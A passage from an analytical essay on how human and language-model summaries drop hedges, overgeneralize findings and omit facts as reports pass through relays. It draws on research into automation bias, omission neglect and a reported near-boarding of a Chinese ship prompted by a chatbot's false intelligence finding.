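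Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often models change the certainty of a statement when they only have to reword it. In one example, a radiologist had listed chronic lung disease among the possible explanations for extra space behind a patient's breastbone, and the model Qwen3 gave it as the explanation. The team had five models paraphrase 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports and had a further model judge which version of each sentence was more certain. The five changed the certainty of 24 to 38 percent of the sentences. Larger and newer models made such changes too:

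| Model | Sentences with changed certainty | Sentences made more certain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.4% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.1% | 9.8% |

These rates are higher than a hospital should expect in practice, because Belem's team deliberately chose half of the sentences for their expressions of uncertainty. People who judged a sample of such pairs also often disagreed about which version was more certain. When models reworded whole X-ray findings, they changed the certainty of only 2 to 5 percent of the statements, though the team has not yet validated that measurement against human judgment. The direction of the errors is more troubling than their number. Most models raise certainty more often than they lower it, so the errors don't average out, and someone who reads many summaries gets a picture that is too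 certain.

Prompt instructions only partly prevent changes in meaning. When Belem and colleagues added instructions to preserve the meaning of scientific findings, invent nothing and keep the original level of certainty, the share of altered paraphrases fell from 50.6 to 40.1 percent. Increases in certainty became about as rare as decreases, so the bias toward greater certainty largely disappeared, but most of the errors remained.

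Spoken reports may lose more of their uncertainty than written ones when summarized. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) counted hedges in transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos and in summaries of them. Summarizing removed many conversational hedges and added a smaller number of formal ones. A soldier on the radio is more likely to say "looks like maybe two trucks, I think" than "available evidence suggests the presence of two vehicles", and a referring doctor on the phone uses similar conversational hedges.

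### From "even chance" to "likely"

In intelligence reports, expressions of probability can have fixed meanings. NATO introduced a standard scale because analysts and readers otherwise interpret such words in their own ways. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, used the scale in an experiment with German soldiers:

| Expression | Probability |
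|---|---|
| Highly likely | More than 90% |
| Likely | 60–90% |
| Even chance | 40–60% |
| Unlikely | 10–40% |
| Highly unlikely | Less than 10% |

A general-purpose language model may treat "likely", "probable" and "a good chance" as interchangeable, as most people do in conversation. When a report uses a fixed scale of probability terms, replacing one term with its neighbor can change a decision.

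Suppose the convoy can either cross the ford or take a long road around it. The long road has a 30 percent chance of getting the ammunition there too late. The ford gets it there in time only if the trucks can cross, and an intelligence officer reports an even chance that they can. The middle of the range for "even chance" is 50 percent, so the ford has a 50 percent chance of failure and the commander should choose the long road. If the summary replaces "even chance" with "likely," the middle of the range is 75 percent. The ford now appears to have only a 25 percent chance of failure, so the commander sends the trucks to the river. The true chance of arriving too late is still 50 percent, 20 points higher than on the long road. Over a hundred such decisions, the change in wording would cause about twenty more late deliveries.

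The ford is the better choice only if the chance of crossing is above 70 percent. "Even chance" covers only values below that. "Likely" covers mostly values above it but also includes 60 to 70 percent, so even a faithful summary could lead the commander to the wrong choice. When a decision is this close, the summary should include the analyst's number if there is one.

*Where did you get that?* (2025), which tests ways of tracing summary sentences back to their sources, had analysts compare machine summaries with the original text. In a report on cyber threats, the source called the compromise of a network "likely", but the model's paraphrase called it "highly likely". Under NATO's definitions, "likely" means a probability of 60 to 90 percent, and "highly likely" means one above 90 percent. The change occurred even though the model was paraphrasing sentences that another program had extracted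 word for word.

NATO analysts also state their confidence in a judgment, separately from its probability. Low confidence means the information is fragmentary or was collected in ways that may be unreliable. "Likely, low confidence" and "likely, high confidence" call for different responses when there is time to send a drone for another look. A summary that shortens both to "likely" keeps the probability but omits the low confidence that would give a commander reason to send the drone.

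### Narrow findings made general

Medical teams and military planners also use summaries of research, which usually leave out the limits of a study. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries turned findings about particular people into findings about people in general, past tense into present tense, or descriptions into recommendations. In one trial, weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, and called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

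Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind, compared with 89 of Llama's summaries of them, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's, and 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The difference between Claude's summaries and the originals was not statistically significant. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries from three of the models with those written by experts for NEJM Journal Watch, which summarizes medical research for physicians. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion.

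Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of an overly broad conclusion, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Lowering the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero cut those odds by 76 percent. But the same setting made the models in the study by Belem and colleagues distort certainty more often, so a hospital would have to test its own summarizer on the error it most wants to avoid.

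The rates overstate the practical danger. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a change from "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats to "does not significantly increase" them as an overgeneralization. This is technically correct because the trial concerned particular coffee drinkers in the past, but few doctors would treat a patient differently because of the tense. Leaving out a dose or an age group could affect treatment, yet a single rate includes both kinds of change.

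The models in that study are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on current ones. The closest study is *Generics in science communication* (2026), which found that models gave general claims more credit than people did and suggests that this may explain why models write so many of them. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about papers on microbes and cancer. Reviewers found no hallucinations or distortions in 75 answers from each, though both models left information out. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because answering a specific question about one paper is easier than deciding which limits a short summary should keep.

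### One account from conflicting reports

*LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (2026) describes early claims in an emergency as often fragmented, exaggerated or contradictory, and argues that automated reports should state how much confidence each claim deserves. How a summary should treat a contradiction also depends on its cause. *Narrative Consolidation* (2025) gives the example of a plane crash, where casualty counts differ between successive news reports because more becomes known, while other contradictions arise because a report is outdated or wrong. If a patrol found the bridge open at 23:00 and the engineers closed it at 04:00, the later report supersedes the earlier one, but if two crews looked at the bridge at 04:00 and disagree, the commander needs both reports.

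When sources conflict, summarizers often give only one version without mentioning the other. *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) explains how this can happen in systems that group similar claims before writing. These systems convert each claim into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then group claims whose lists are similar. The lists for "30 killed" and "47 killed" are similar, so the system may treat the two claims as one fact and keep a single figure. Guan's own system also tests whether each claim implies the other before merging them. Without that test, the share of correct merges fell from 90 to 71 percent.

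A plain instruction to summarize does not reliably preserve a disagreement between sources either. In *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026) gave a model conflicting claims from the Romanian and Turkish articles on a night attack by Vlad the Impaler in 1462. When told simply to summarize, the model often adopted one side's version, and its summaries scored 0.60 out of 1 for preserving the conflict. The score rose to 1.00 when the instruction was to state which source claimed what and leave the dispute unresolved. The test was small, covered a single battle, and used another model to do the scoring. *ConflictScore* (2026), which covers many types of conflict, found only limited gains from instructions to give a balanced answer. It also warns that models tend to merge or overlook contradictory details when they check claims against all the documents at once. The convoy's summarizer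 works under much the same conditions, with sixty reports in a single input.

Running the summarizer again and comparing the results may not expose the problem. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had models answer each question ten times. On a set of artificial financial texts, when a model got a question wrong, all ten of its answers had the same meaning 99 percent of the time. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the team grouped answers using a kind of numerical similarity that can rate "30 deaths" and "47 deaths" as equivalent. Even so, getting the same answer repeatedly is weak evidence that it is right.

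The convoy summary could keep the disagreement in one of its six lines: "Bridge at 04:00: drone crew reports intact, patrol reports one span down." This is longer than "Bridge damaged but usable", but it shows the commander that somebody needs to check the bridge again before the trucks arrive.

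## How errors pass from one report to the next

Suppose the summary includes the line "Bridge at 04:00: drone crew reports intact, patrol reports one span down". The operations officer finds it too long for a briefing slide, trusts the drone crew more than the patrol, and writes "bridge assessed as usable". That judgment may be sound, but the commander sees only the conclusion and cannot know that the two reports conflicted.

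James March and Herbert Simon named this process uncertainty absorption in *Organizations* (1958). It occurs when someone draws an inference from a body of evidence and passes the inference up the organization without the evidence. March and Simon pointed out that recipients are free to disbelieve the inference but can rarely check it, so they mostly have to trust whoever drew it.

No large organization could avoid passing on conclusions without all the evidence behind them, since a commander who insisted on seeing all of it would have to read sixty reports. The practice is hard to police because each step looks harmless. For example, a patrol radios that one span of a bridge appeared to be down when seen from 400 metres away in the dark. The clerk who keeps the log types "one span down", and the summarizer shortens this to "bridge down". Each has removed only a few words, but a commander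 who knew about the distance and the dark would have sent somebody to check.

### Retelling by people

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied chains of retelling in *Remembering* (1932), using a method he called serial reproduction. One person read a story twice and wrote it down from memory a little later. Each person after that did the same with the previous person's version. The versions became shorter and more ordinary. In his best-known text, a Native American story about a young man who joins a war party of ghosts, the ghosts soon disappeared. Names and numbers seldom survived more than a few retellings, and some opinions ended up reversed. People tended to keep what fitted their idea of a story, so a report that a usually open bridge has closed could be lost or changed in the same way.

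Bartlett's subjects had only their memories, and people with notes do better. In *Pilot study to show the loss of important data in nursing handover* (Pothier and colleagues, 2005), nurses passed details of twelve fictional patients through five successive handovers. When they only talked, all the information was lost after three handovers. When they took notes, 31 percent of it was still correct after five. When they also had a typed sheet, they lost almost nothing. A similar experiment with doctors, *An experimental comparison of handover methods* (Bhabra and colleagues, 2007), found that 2.5 percent of the information survived with talk alone, 85.5 percent with notes and 99 percent with a printed sheet. The benefit of notes differed widely between the two experiments, but the methods ranked in the same order. The sheet works because everyone in the chain reads the same document, whereas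 a listener gets only the previous person's version.

Real emergency departments lose a lot of information in a single handover. Maughan, Lei and Cydulka (2011), in *ED handoffs*, observed shift changes covering 992 patients. The departing doctors left out physical examination findings for 45 percent of the patients and laboratory results for 29 percent. They misstated examination findings for 13 percent and laboratory results for 4 percent. Omissions outnumbered other errors, as they do in machine summaries.

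Many of those findings may have been normal and not worth mentioning. That explanation is less plausible for danger signs such as low blood pressure and low oxygen. *Communication of Vital Signs at Emergency Department Handoff* (Venkatesh and colleagues, 2015) covered 1,163 handovers. Doctors failed to mention low blood pressure for 42 percent of the patients who had had it, and low oxygen for 74 percent. Structured handover programmes aim to reduce such omissions. Even without one, the arriving doctor can catch an omission by asking a question or examining the patient.

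### Retelling by language models

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had language models translate short texts from English into another language and back, up to 100 times. One text was a news item about a lorry driver fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrote off a car worth £50,000. After ten round trips through Thai, the story was that a bus had been fined $50,000. After fifty, it was that the bus had received $50,000 in compensation because a rock had hit it. The figure 50,000 appeared at every stage, so a check that searched for the number would have missed the change in its meaning.

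The damage depended on the language. News articles lost an average of 0.4 points of factual accuracy (out of 100) each time Llama-3.1-8B translated them into French and back, and 1.8 points with Thai. Setting the temperature near zero almost stopped the decline after the first two round trips, and stricter instructions also reduced it. The models tested were small and are now old.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested a setup closer to what happens in an office. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model received that message with the same instruction, and this continued for 100 steps. They ran the chain 100 times and tracked 26 items from the article. On average, 8.8 of them, or 34 percent, remained at the end. Names,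 places and the main sum of money tended to survive, while vote counts, percentages, quotations and hedges tended to disappear, including a councilman's warning that the budget was likely to increase. People who read texts from the end of such chains found them more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts.

This is uncertainty absorption by machine. The last step, in which the researchers told the model to prepare the final text for a human reader, did not undo it. The average rose only from 8.7 items to 8.8.

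Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, found far less loss. Each test message contained twelve facts, such as who owned a task and when it was due, and passed through six relays. With DeepSeek-v4-flash as the relay, at least 97.3 percent of the facts survived in each of five message formats. The main reason is probably the instruction, since Zeng told every relay to pass on the complete message, while Ghafouri and Ferrara asked for the important parts. A capable model can copy a short message many times with little loss, but a summarizer has to choose what to keep at each relay and may drop the bridge each time.

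Even with the instruction, a version of Qwen2.5 small enough to run on a single home-computer graphics card preserved only 61 to 82 percent of the facts, depending on the format. Zeng notes that cost pressure is leading organizations to use small models to relay information, so a headquarters might buy an excellent summarizer and then have a cheap model reformat its output.

Models also damage text when they edit it. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, asked 19 models to make and then undo a series of changes to documents from 52 professions, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and merging it again. A perfect model would have restored the original each time. After 20 edits, three of the best models of early 2026 had corrupted about 25 percent of the content on average. The errors were few but severe, and nothing in the documents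 flagged them. Performance on short tests was a poor predictor of performance over many edits. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 percent after two edits, but 48.3 and 64.1 percent after twenty.

### Summaries of summaries

Many software agents keep a running summary and update it with new material, much as the staff in the Small Wars Journal exercise reused their summaries. With every update, the text gets further from the evidence.

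Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much this costs. Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules, which a designer could state in 300 characters or fewer. In the basic chain, eight copies of a model each played one round, then wrote a note of at most 300 characters for the next player. Other versions changed what the writer of the note could see, or did away with the note. These are the average scores of gpt-6.1-sol in the later rounds of the ten games where the basic chain fell furthest behind a single player that remembered every round:

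| What the player had from earlier rounds | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A 300-character note, written from the previous note and one round | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note, written from the record of all earlier rounds | 3.47 |
| The full record, with no note | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of playing every round | 4.24 |

A new player given the full record scored as well as one that had played every round, so changing players did not itself lower the score. Shortening the record to 300 characters once lowered the score by 0.82 points. Writing each note from the previous one lowered it by a further 1.82 points, or 70 percent of the total loss. Across all 56 games the gap was smaller, with scores of 3.77 for the basic chain, 4.16 for notes written from the full record and 4.41 for a player with its own memory.

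Better instructions hardly helped. When Liu asked for a ledger of what the players had confirmed, ruled out and left open, the score was 1.57. Asking the writer to revise the inherited note raised it only to 1.98. But a note five times as long brought the score to 3.83, probably because it had room for observations that nobody yet understood.

The convoy's headquarters could lose a warning in this way. On Monday a patrol sees two men by a culvert, and on Tuesday and Wednesday other patrols see the same. Each sighting is trivial on its own, so a running summary drops it each night. Together they might mean that somebody is burying a mine. A summarizer could notice the pattern if it had all three days' reports, but not if it had only Wednesday's reports and Tuesday's summary. Liu's games somewhat exaggerate this problem, because their players had to discover the rules, whereas an engineer who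 reports a closed bridge has already worked out what matters.

A running summary can lose a plain fact too. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) follows one line, about a shopper's favourite skincare brand, through an assistant's notes as gpt-6-luna repeatedly rewrote them. In session 8 the line was 40 percent of the way through the notes. By session 30 newer material had pushed it to 93 percent. The notes then outgrew their word limit, the software cut text from the end, and the line was gone by session 35. In session 50 the only remaining line on skincare was about the shopper's niece, so anyone who searched the notes for the shopper's skincare habits would have found the niece's instead.

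### The odds of reaching the commander

Suppose the engineers' report passes through three relays. A clerk enters it in a log, a language model condenses the log, and the operations officer writes the briefing. If each relay independently passes on the report with probability 0.9, the report reaches the commander with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The probability that it gets lost is 0.271, more than one in four.

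| Chance that one relay keeps the report | Chance after three relays | Chance after six relays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0.636 | 0.405 |
| 0.90 | 0.729 | 0.531 |
| 0.95 | 0.857 | 0.735 |
| 0.99 | 0.970 | 0.941 |

The first row comes from *RECON* (2025), which describes a system that condenses search results before answering a question. In 14 of 100 samples, the summarizer lost relevant information that the documents contained. In failures that *RECON* reproduces, the summary incorrectly stated that the documents held nothing relevant. For a commander, that would be worse than a blank, because a commander who might have asked about a blank is less likely to ask after reading "no obstacles reported". The assumed 0.9 also fits Liu's notes fairly well. When one note stated a rule correctly, the next did so 89 percent of the time with gpt-6.1-sol and 87 percent with gpt-6-astra.

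The three probabilities can differ. A relay that condenses sixty reports into six lines will lose far more than one that copies six lines onto a slide. If the model keeps the mention of the bridge with probability 0.5 and the two people each keep it with probability 0.95, it survives all three steps with probability of about 0.45. If the two people never dropped it, that would rise only to 0.5, so the headquarters should work on the summarizer first.

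Long chains also don't lose facts at the steady rate the multiplication implies. A chain that ended with 8.8 of the 26 items in Ghafouri and Ferrara's article was already down to about nine after twenty steps, and then hardly changed. If every item had faced the same risk at every step, about 21 would have remained at that point. Some items disappeared almost at once, while others were almost never lost. The average of 0.9 might likewise combine reports of enemy contact, which nearly always get through, with reports of load limits, which seldom do.

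### Relays that lose the same facts

The calculation also assumed that the relays fail independently. Suppose instead that all three use the same model and the same template, which has a heading for enemy activity but none for load limits. If one report in ten concerns a load limit, each relay still keeps 90 percent of the reports, but all three drop the same tenth. The share that survives the whole chain is therefore 0.9, better than 0.729, but reports about load limits never get through.

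Shared weaknesses in summarizers do the most harm when someone uses one summary to check another. Suppose that on one night in five the engineers report a closed bridge on the shortest route. Each summarizer includes such a report with probability 0.9 and never invents one. If tonight's summary doesn't mention a closed bridge, there is still a 2.4 percent chance that the engineers reported one (0.02 divided by 0.82). The commander asks for a second summary of the same reports, and it doesn't mention a closed bridge either. If the two summarizers omit facts independently, the chance falls to about 0.25 percent. If they always omit the same facts, it stays at 2.4 percent, and the second summary adds no evidence even though it appears to confirm the first.

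Models from one developer seem to share weaknesses. In Liu's experiment, gpt-6.1-sol and gpt-6-astra lost most through their notes in largely the same games, with a rank correlation of 0.60 (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). The losses of four weaker models, one of them from another developer, had almost no relation to the losses of these two. A second summary from a very different model may therefore be a better check, although the weaker models' losses differed partly because they struggled with games that the stronger ones found easy. Running the same model again is a poor check because it can repeat the same wrong answer, as happened in the study by Pawar and colleagues.

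A different model does not help if both read the same file and the engineers' report arrived too late to be in it.

### What a later relay can repair

An operations officer may catch a false line about bridge repairs by noticing that no repair team was on the road that night, but if the summary omits the bridge, the officer has nothing to question. A briefing written from that summary can reproduce it accurately, and a checker that compares the two will not detect the omission.

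*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) puts the limit in terms of information theory. Let X be the original reports, Z a summary written from them, and A the answer to a question that somebody asks later, such as whether heavy trucks can cross. The mutual information I(A; X) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about A. Then

I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X)

for any method of producing Z from X alone. Mathematicians call this the data processing inequality. A summary can make the answer easier to find, but cannot contain more information about it than the reports did. *ConCise* (2026) extends the argument to a summary that a model rewrites whenever new material arrives. Unless the later material repeats an early fact, no rewriting can add to what the summary holds about that fact, and each one may take something away.

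A relay can therefore restore the missing information about the bridge only with help from outside the chain, such as a second report, a phone call or another look at the original. A summarizer at headquarters cannot inspect the bridge, but Liu's players could discover a missing rule by playing another round before writing their own notes. As a result, when a note lacked a rule, the next note supplied it about 15 percent of the time.

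Even visible errors often survive. With gpt-6.1-sol, the next note in Liu's chains corrected a wrong rule in 16 percent of cases and repeated it in 60 percent. With gpt-6-astra, the figures were 20 and 49 percent. Zeng deliberately introduced an error halfway along chains of six relays by the small Qwen model, using software to replace the name of a task's owner with another plausible name. The wrong name survived the remaining three relays in 83 to 100 percent of the chains, depending on the format. Where the software left the correct name in place, that name survived in 86 to 100 percent, so the relays preserved the wrong name about as reliably as the correct one. Zeng acknowledges that the test was somewhat unfair, because nothing else in the message conflicted with the wrong name. But many errors in urgent reports are of this kind, and a changed grid reference or drug dose may look as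 plausible as the right one.

Zeng found that the wrong name had no detectable effect on the other eleven facts in the message. An error about a fact on which others depend might spread further, but Zeng did not test that kind of error.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

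The fullest account of how the report came about is a newsletter's retelling of CNN's story, so its details deserve some caution. Brittiney V (2026) writes in *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* that an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public shipping data with classified signals intelligence and concluded that the cargo was nuclear. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which went up the chain of command.

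The military made plans to intercept the ship. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports, citing CNN, that armed personnel were planning to board and military planes were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, someone discovered that a chatbot had produced the finding and that it was wrong. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not learn what the ship was really carrying.

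It is unclear who caught the error. The Jerusalem Post says a special operations command analyst found that AI had generated the report. Its next sentence mentions a chatbot "used by the analyst", which makes it sound as if the same person made the mistake and discovered it. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) credits unnamed officials. Brittiney V writes that officials halted the operation after "someone" dug into the report. The Jerusalem Post may have merged two people into one while condensing CNN's story, though this is only a guess.

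The retellings also differ in the number of sources they mention. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) refers to four anonymous sources, and Brittiney V mentions a fifth. The rest of the newsletter's headline is "USA Almost Struck Chinese Ship", but its text describes a plan to board, as does Schuler (2026) in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. A staff officer who saw only the newsletter's headline would report that the US had nearly fired on the ship.

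The nuclear finding was a hallucination, so the case does not show how often machine summaries omit facts. It also rests entirely on unnamed sources, and according to Brittiney V neither the Pentagon nor the command commented. It is still the clearest published example of a relay that hid where a claim came from. The analyst could see that the original answer came from a chatbot. The second use of AI then put the same claim into a type of document that, in Brittiney V's words, officers "are trained to treat as vetted". This reformatting could make the claim more credible without changing it. Somebody had to find out where the report came from, which suggests that it did not plainly state its origin. A line such as "cargo identified by chatbot, not confirmed" might have led the first reader to ask for confirmation before any aircraft took off.

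The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* covers the inquiry into a missile strike on an Iranian school in late February, which killed an estimated 120 children. Citing the Los Angeles Times, it reports that the central failures were an unheeded note from an intelligence analyst identifying the building as a school and military systems that did not exchange data. It does not trace either failure to a machine summary. But the outcome was like that of the missing bridge, because the military had the decisive fact on file and still carried out the strike.

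## Why readers fail to notice missing information

People are bad at noticing that something is absent, even in subjects they know well, and an automated aid can make them worse at it. The commander knows that heavy trucks need strong bridges, but may not notice that the summary has no line about bridges. The omission would do little harm if the commander noticed it and phoned the engineers.

### The car that would not start

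*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested this with a diagram of the reasons a car may fail to start. A fault tree sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. This one had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. College students imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that would not start and estimated how many delays each branch had caused.

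*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that some students got a full tree with six named branches, while others got a pruned tree with three of those branches removed. Students with the full tree attributed 39.0 percent of delays to the three branches missing from the pruned tree (starting system, ignition and mischief) and 7.8 percent to "all other problems". If students with the pruned tree had noticed the gap, they should have attributed 46.8 percent to other problems, but they attributed only 14.0 percent. They gave most of the missing delays to the branches they could still see, so the battery's share rose from 26.4 to 43.2 percent.

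The researchers repeated the experiment with professional car mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average.

| Branches removed | Who judged the pruned tree | What "other" should have been | What "other" was | Share of the missing delays restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting, ignition, mischief | 29 students | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Battery, fuel, engine | 26 students | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
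| Starting, ignition, mischief | 16 mechanics | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

The last column is the rise in "other" divided by the removed branches' share of the full tree. Slovic and colleagues say the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, since on the same tree the mechanics restored 41 percent of what was missing and the students restored 16 percent. The groups were small, so these percentages are rough. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a similar result: people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully. So expertise helps, but even the mechanics overlooked more than half of what the researchers had removed.

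In a second experiment, people who saw a pruned fault tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. This is the more worrying result for readers of summaries, because listing fewer dangers made the overall danger seem smaller.

Suppose convoys on a road fail to get through on 20 trips out of 100, and a summary covers the causes of 53 percent of those failures, about the same share as the first pruned tree covered. About nine of the 20 failures then have causes missing from the summary, but a commander who judged as the students did would expect about three. If the summary reports that none of the listed dangers is present tonight, the commander will think the remaining risk is less than a third of what it is.

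The students also had instructions warning that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility, and a tree with a line for whatever was missing. The commander has neither when a six-line summary leaves something out without marking the omission.

### Whether to trust silence

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tries to separate three of the explanations psychologists have proposed for the pruning effect: availability, ambiguity and credibility. Availability means that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and a missing branch brings up few examples. Ambiguity means that people may be unsure where a fault belongs, and so may assign some faults from the missing branches to the branches that remain. Credibility means that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important causes.

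The credibility explanation treats the reader as more reasonable than the other explanations do. A commander may reason that the summary would have mentioned a closed bridge if there had been one. That reasoning is often sound when a good staff officer wrote the summary, but when a machine wrote it, its soundness depends on how often the machine leaves such things out.

On the road where the engineers report a closed bridge one night in five, a summarizer that includes 90 percent of such reports leaves a 2.4 percent chance that they reported a closure when the summary mentions none. If it included only 51 percent of them, as Llama-3.3-70B did with the important sentences in hospital records, the chance would be about 11 percent. The commander would see the same page in both cases, and few headquarters have measured how often their summarizer omits such reports.

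### Omission neglect

Francis Bacon complained in 1620 that people pay little or no attention to things they cannot see. Consumer researchers now call this omission neglect, and have studied it mostly by describing products and leaving out facts that a buyer would want. Someone who knows only two facts about a camera should have a moderate, tentative opinion of it. In *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues ran three experiments to find out why people instead form opinions more extreme and more confident than such limited information warrants. The title suggests one answer, that people give too much importance to the information they have. The students shown the fault trees did the same with the branches in front of them.

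Overconfidence makes missing information dangerous in a headquarters, because a commander who feels unsure might phone to check. Feeling sure is also a poor guide to being right. When Slovic and colleagues asked people which of two causes of death was more common, those who put their odds of being right at 100 to 1 were right only 73 percent of the time. Slovic and colleagues think a main reason is that people do not realize how shaky the assumptions behind their knowledge are.

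Omission neglect is strongest when people judge one thing on its own, and comparison makes omissions easier to notice. If the commander has summaries of two routes and only the northern one includes a line such as "bridge carries 60 tonnes", its absence from the southern one stands out. Comparison helps only if the information appears in at least one of the summaries. A template with no heading for load limits would remove the line from both, and the comparison would look complete.

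The kind of decision matters too. *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation* found that people were more likely to notice omissions without prompting when the decision was near rather than distant, and when they were thinking in concrete rather than abstract terms. The convoy commander's decision is very near and concrete, which is a good reason to expect officers to notice more omissions than shoppers choosing a camera. However, the people in the laboratory did not have to decide while also dealing with a radio, waiting staff and a unit running out of ammunition.

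### When the aid gives no alert

Research on cockpits comes closer to urgent work, but there "omission error" means a person's failure to act because an automated aid gave no alert, not a fact missing from a text. A missing fact can lead to such a failure, as when a summarizer leaves out a warning about a bridge and the commander therefore fails to avoid it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed points on a map or when a gauge moved into its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The aid was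 silent on six of the 100 events and gave a false instruction on six others. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six silent events, or 41 percent, while students without it missed 0.18 of them, or 3 percent. The students with the aid also followed 65 percent of the false instructions, even though a correct gauge or map was on the same screen.

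The students who used the aid guessed that it announced 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent. They knew that it missed some events and even overestimated how often, so blind faith in the machine does not explain well why they overlooked events it did not announce. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to miss more of these events (a correlation of 0.44). Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports a similar explanation from Skitka and her colleagues, who compare the computer to a teammate. People cheer less loudly in a crowd than alone, and they may watch the gauges less closely when a computer is also monitoring them.

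A summary that leaves something out can have the same effect. The engineers' report corresponds to the gauge, and the summary to the aid. The report is on file and correct, but the commander, like the students, gets no alert and does not look. The commander's position is worse mainly because a student could check a gauge at a glance, whereas reading sixty reports takes 25 minutes. But the students had to steer the whole time, so a commander who can give the summary full attention for even one minute may do better.

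Students with the aid did better overall, handling 88.7 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.7 for those without it. As a rough estimate from Skitka's averages, students with the aid missed a little over two more of the six events it failed to report. On the other 94 events, they made about 9 errors, compared with 16 for students without it. The aid was therefore worth having unless missing an event it failed to report did more than about three times as much harm as any other error. All errors counted equally in the simulator, but on the road, missing a bridge closure can easily do more harm than missing three remarks about the weather.

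### Professional pilots

Trained pilots also make these errors, which matters because experiments on students with a joystick are weak evidence about professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerized displays fly simulated scenarios in which they could miss unannounced events or follow false instructions. The researchers also varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance, but this made no significant difference. When they looked at the results afterwards, however, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable, so telling pilots to feel that way might achieve little.

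The pilots also tended to "remember" cues that they had expected but that were not there. A commander whose trucks are stuck at the closed bridge might sincerely remember reading that the bridges were clear. Investigators need the saved text of the summary because the reader may remember information it did not contain.

Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the display falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Following a false alert is not an omission error, but a commander may show the same gap between belief and action, sincerely agreeing that summaries can omit things and still acting on one as if it were complete.

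### Warnings and a second pair of eyes

A warning at the top of each summary would solve much of the problem if warnings were enough to prevent omission errors. Skitka tested this with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs, all with the aid. In training, some learned that they could check the aid's instructions, some learned that they had to, and others learned about both kinds of error and how to avoid them. Half also saw the word "Verify" whenever the aid gave an instruction. As before, the aid failed to report six events and gave six false instructions.

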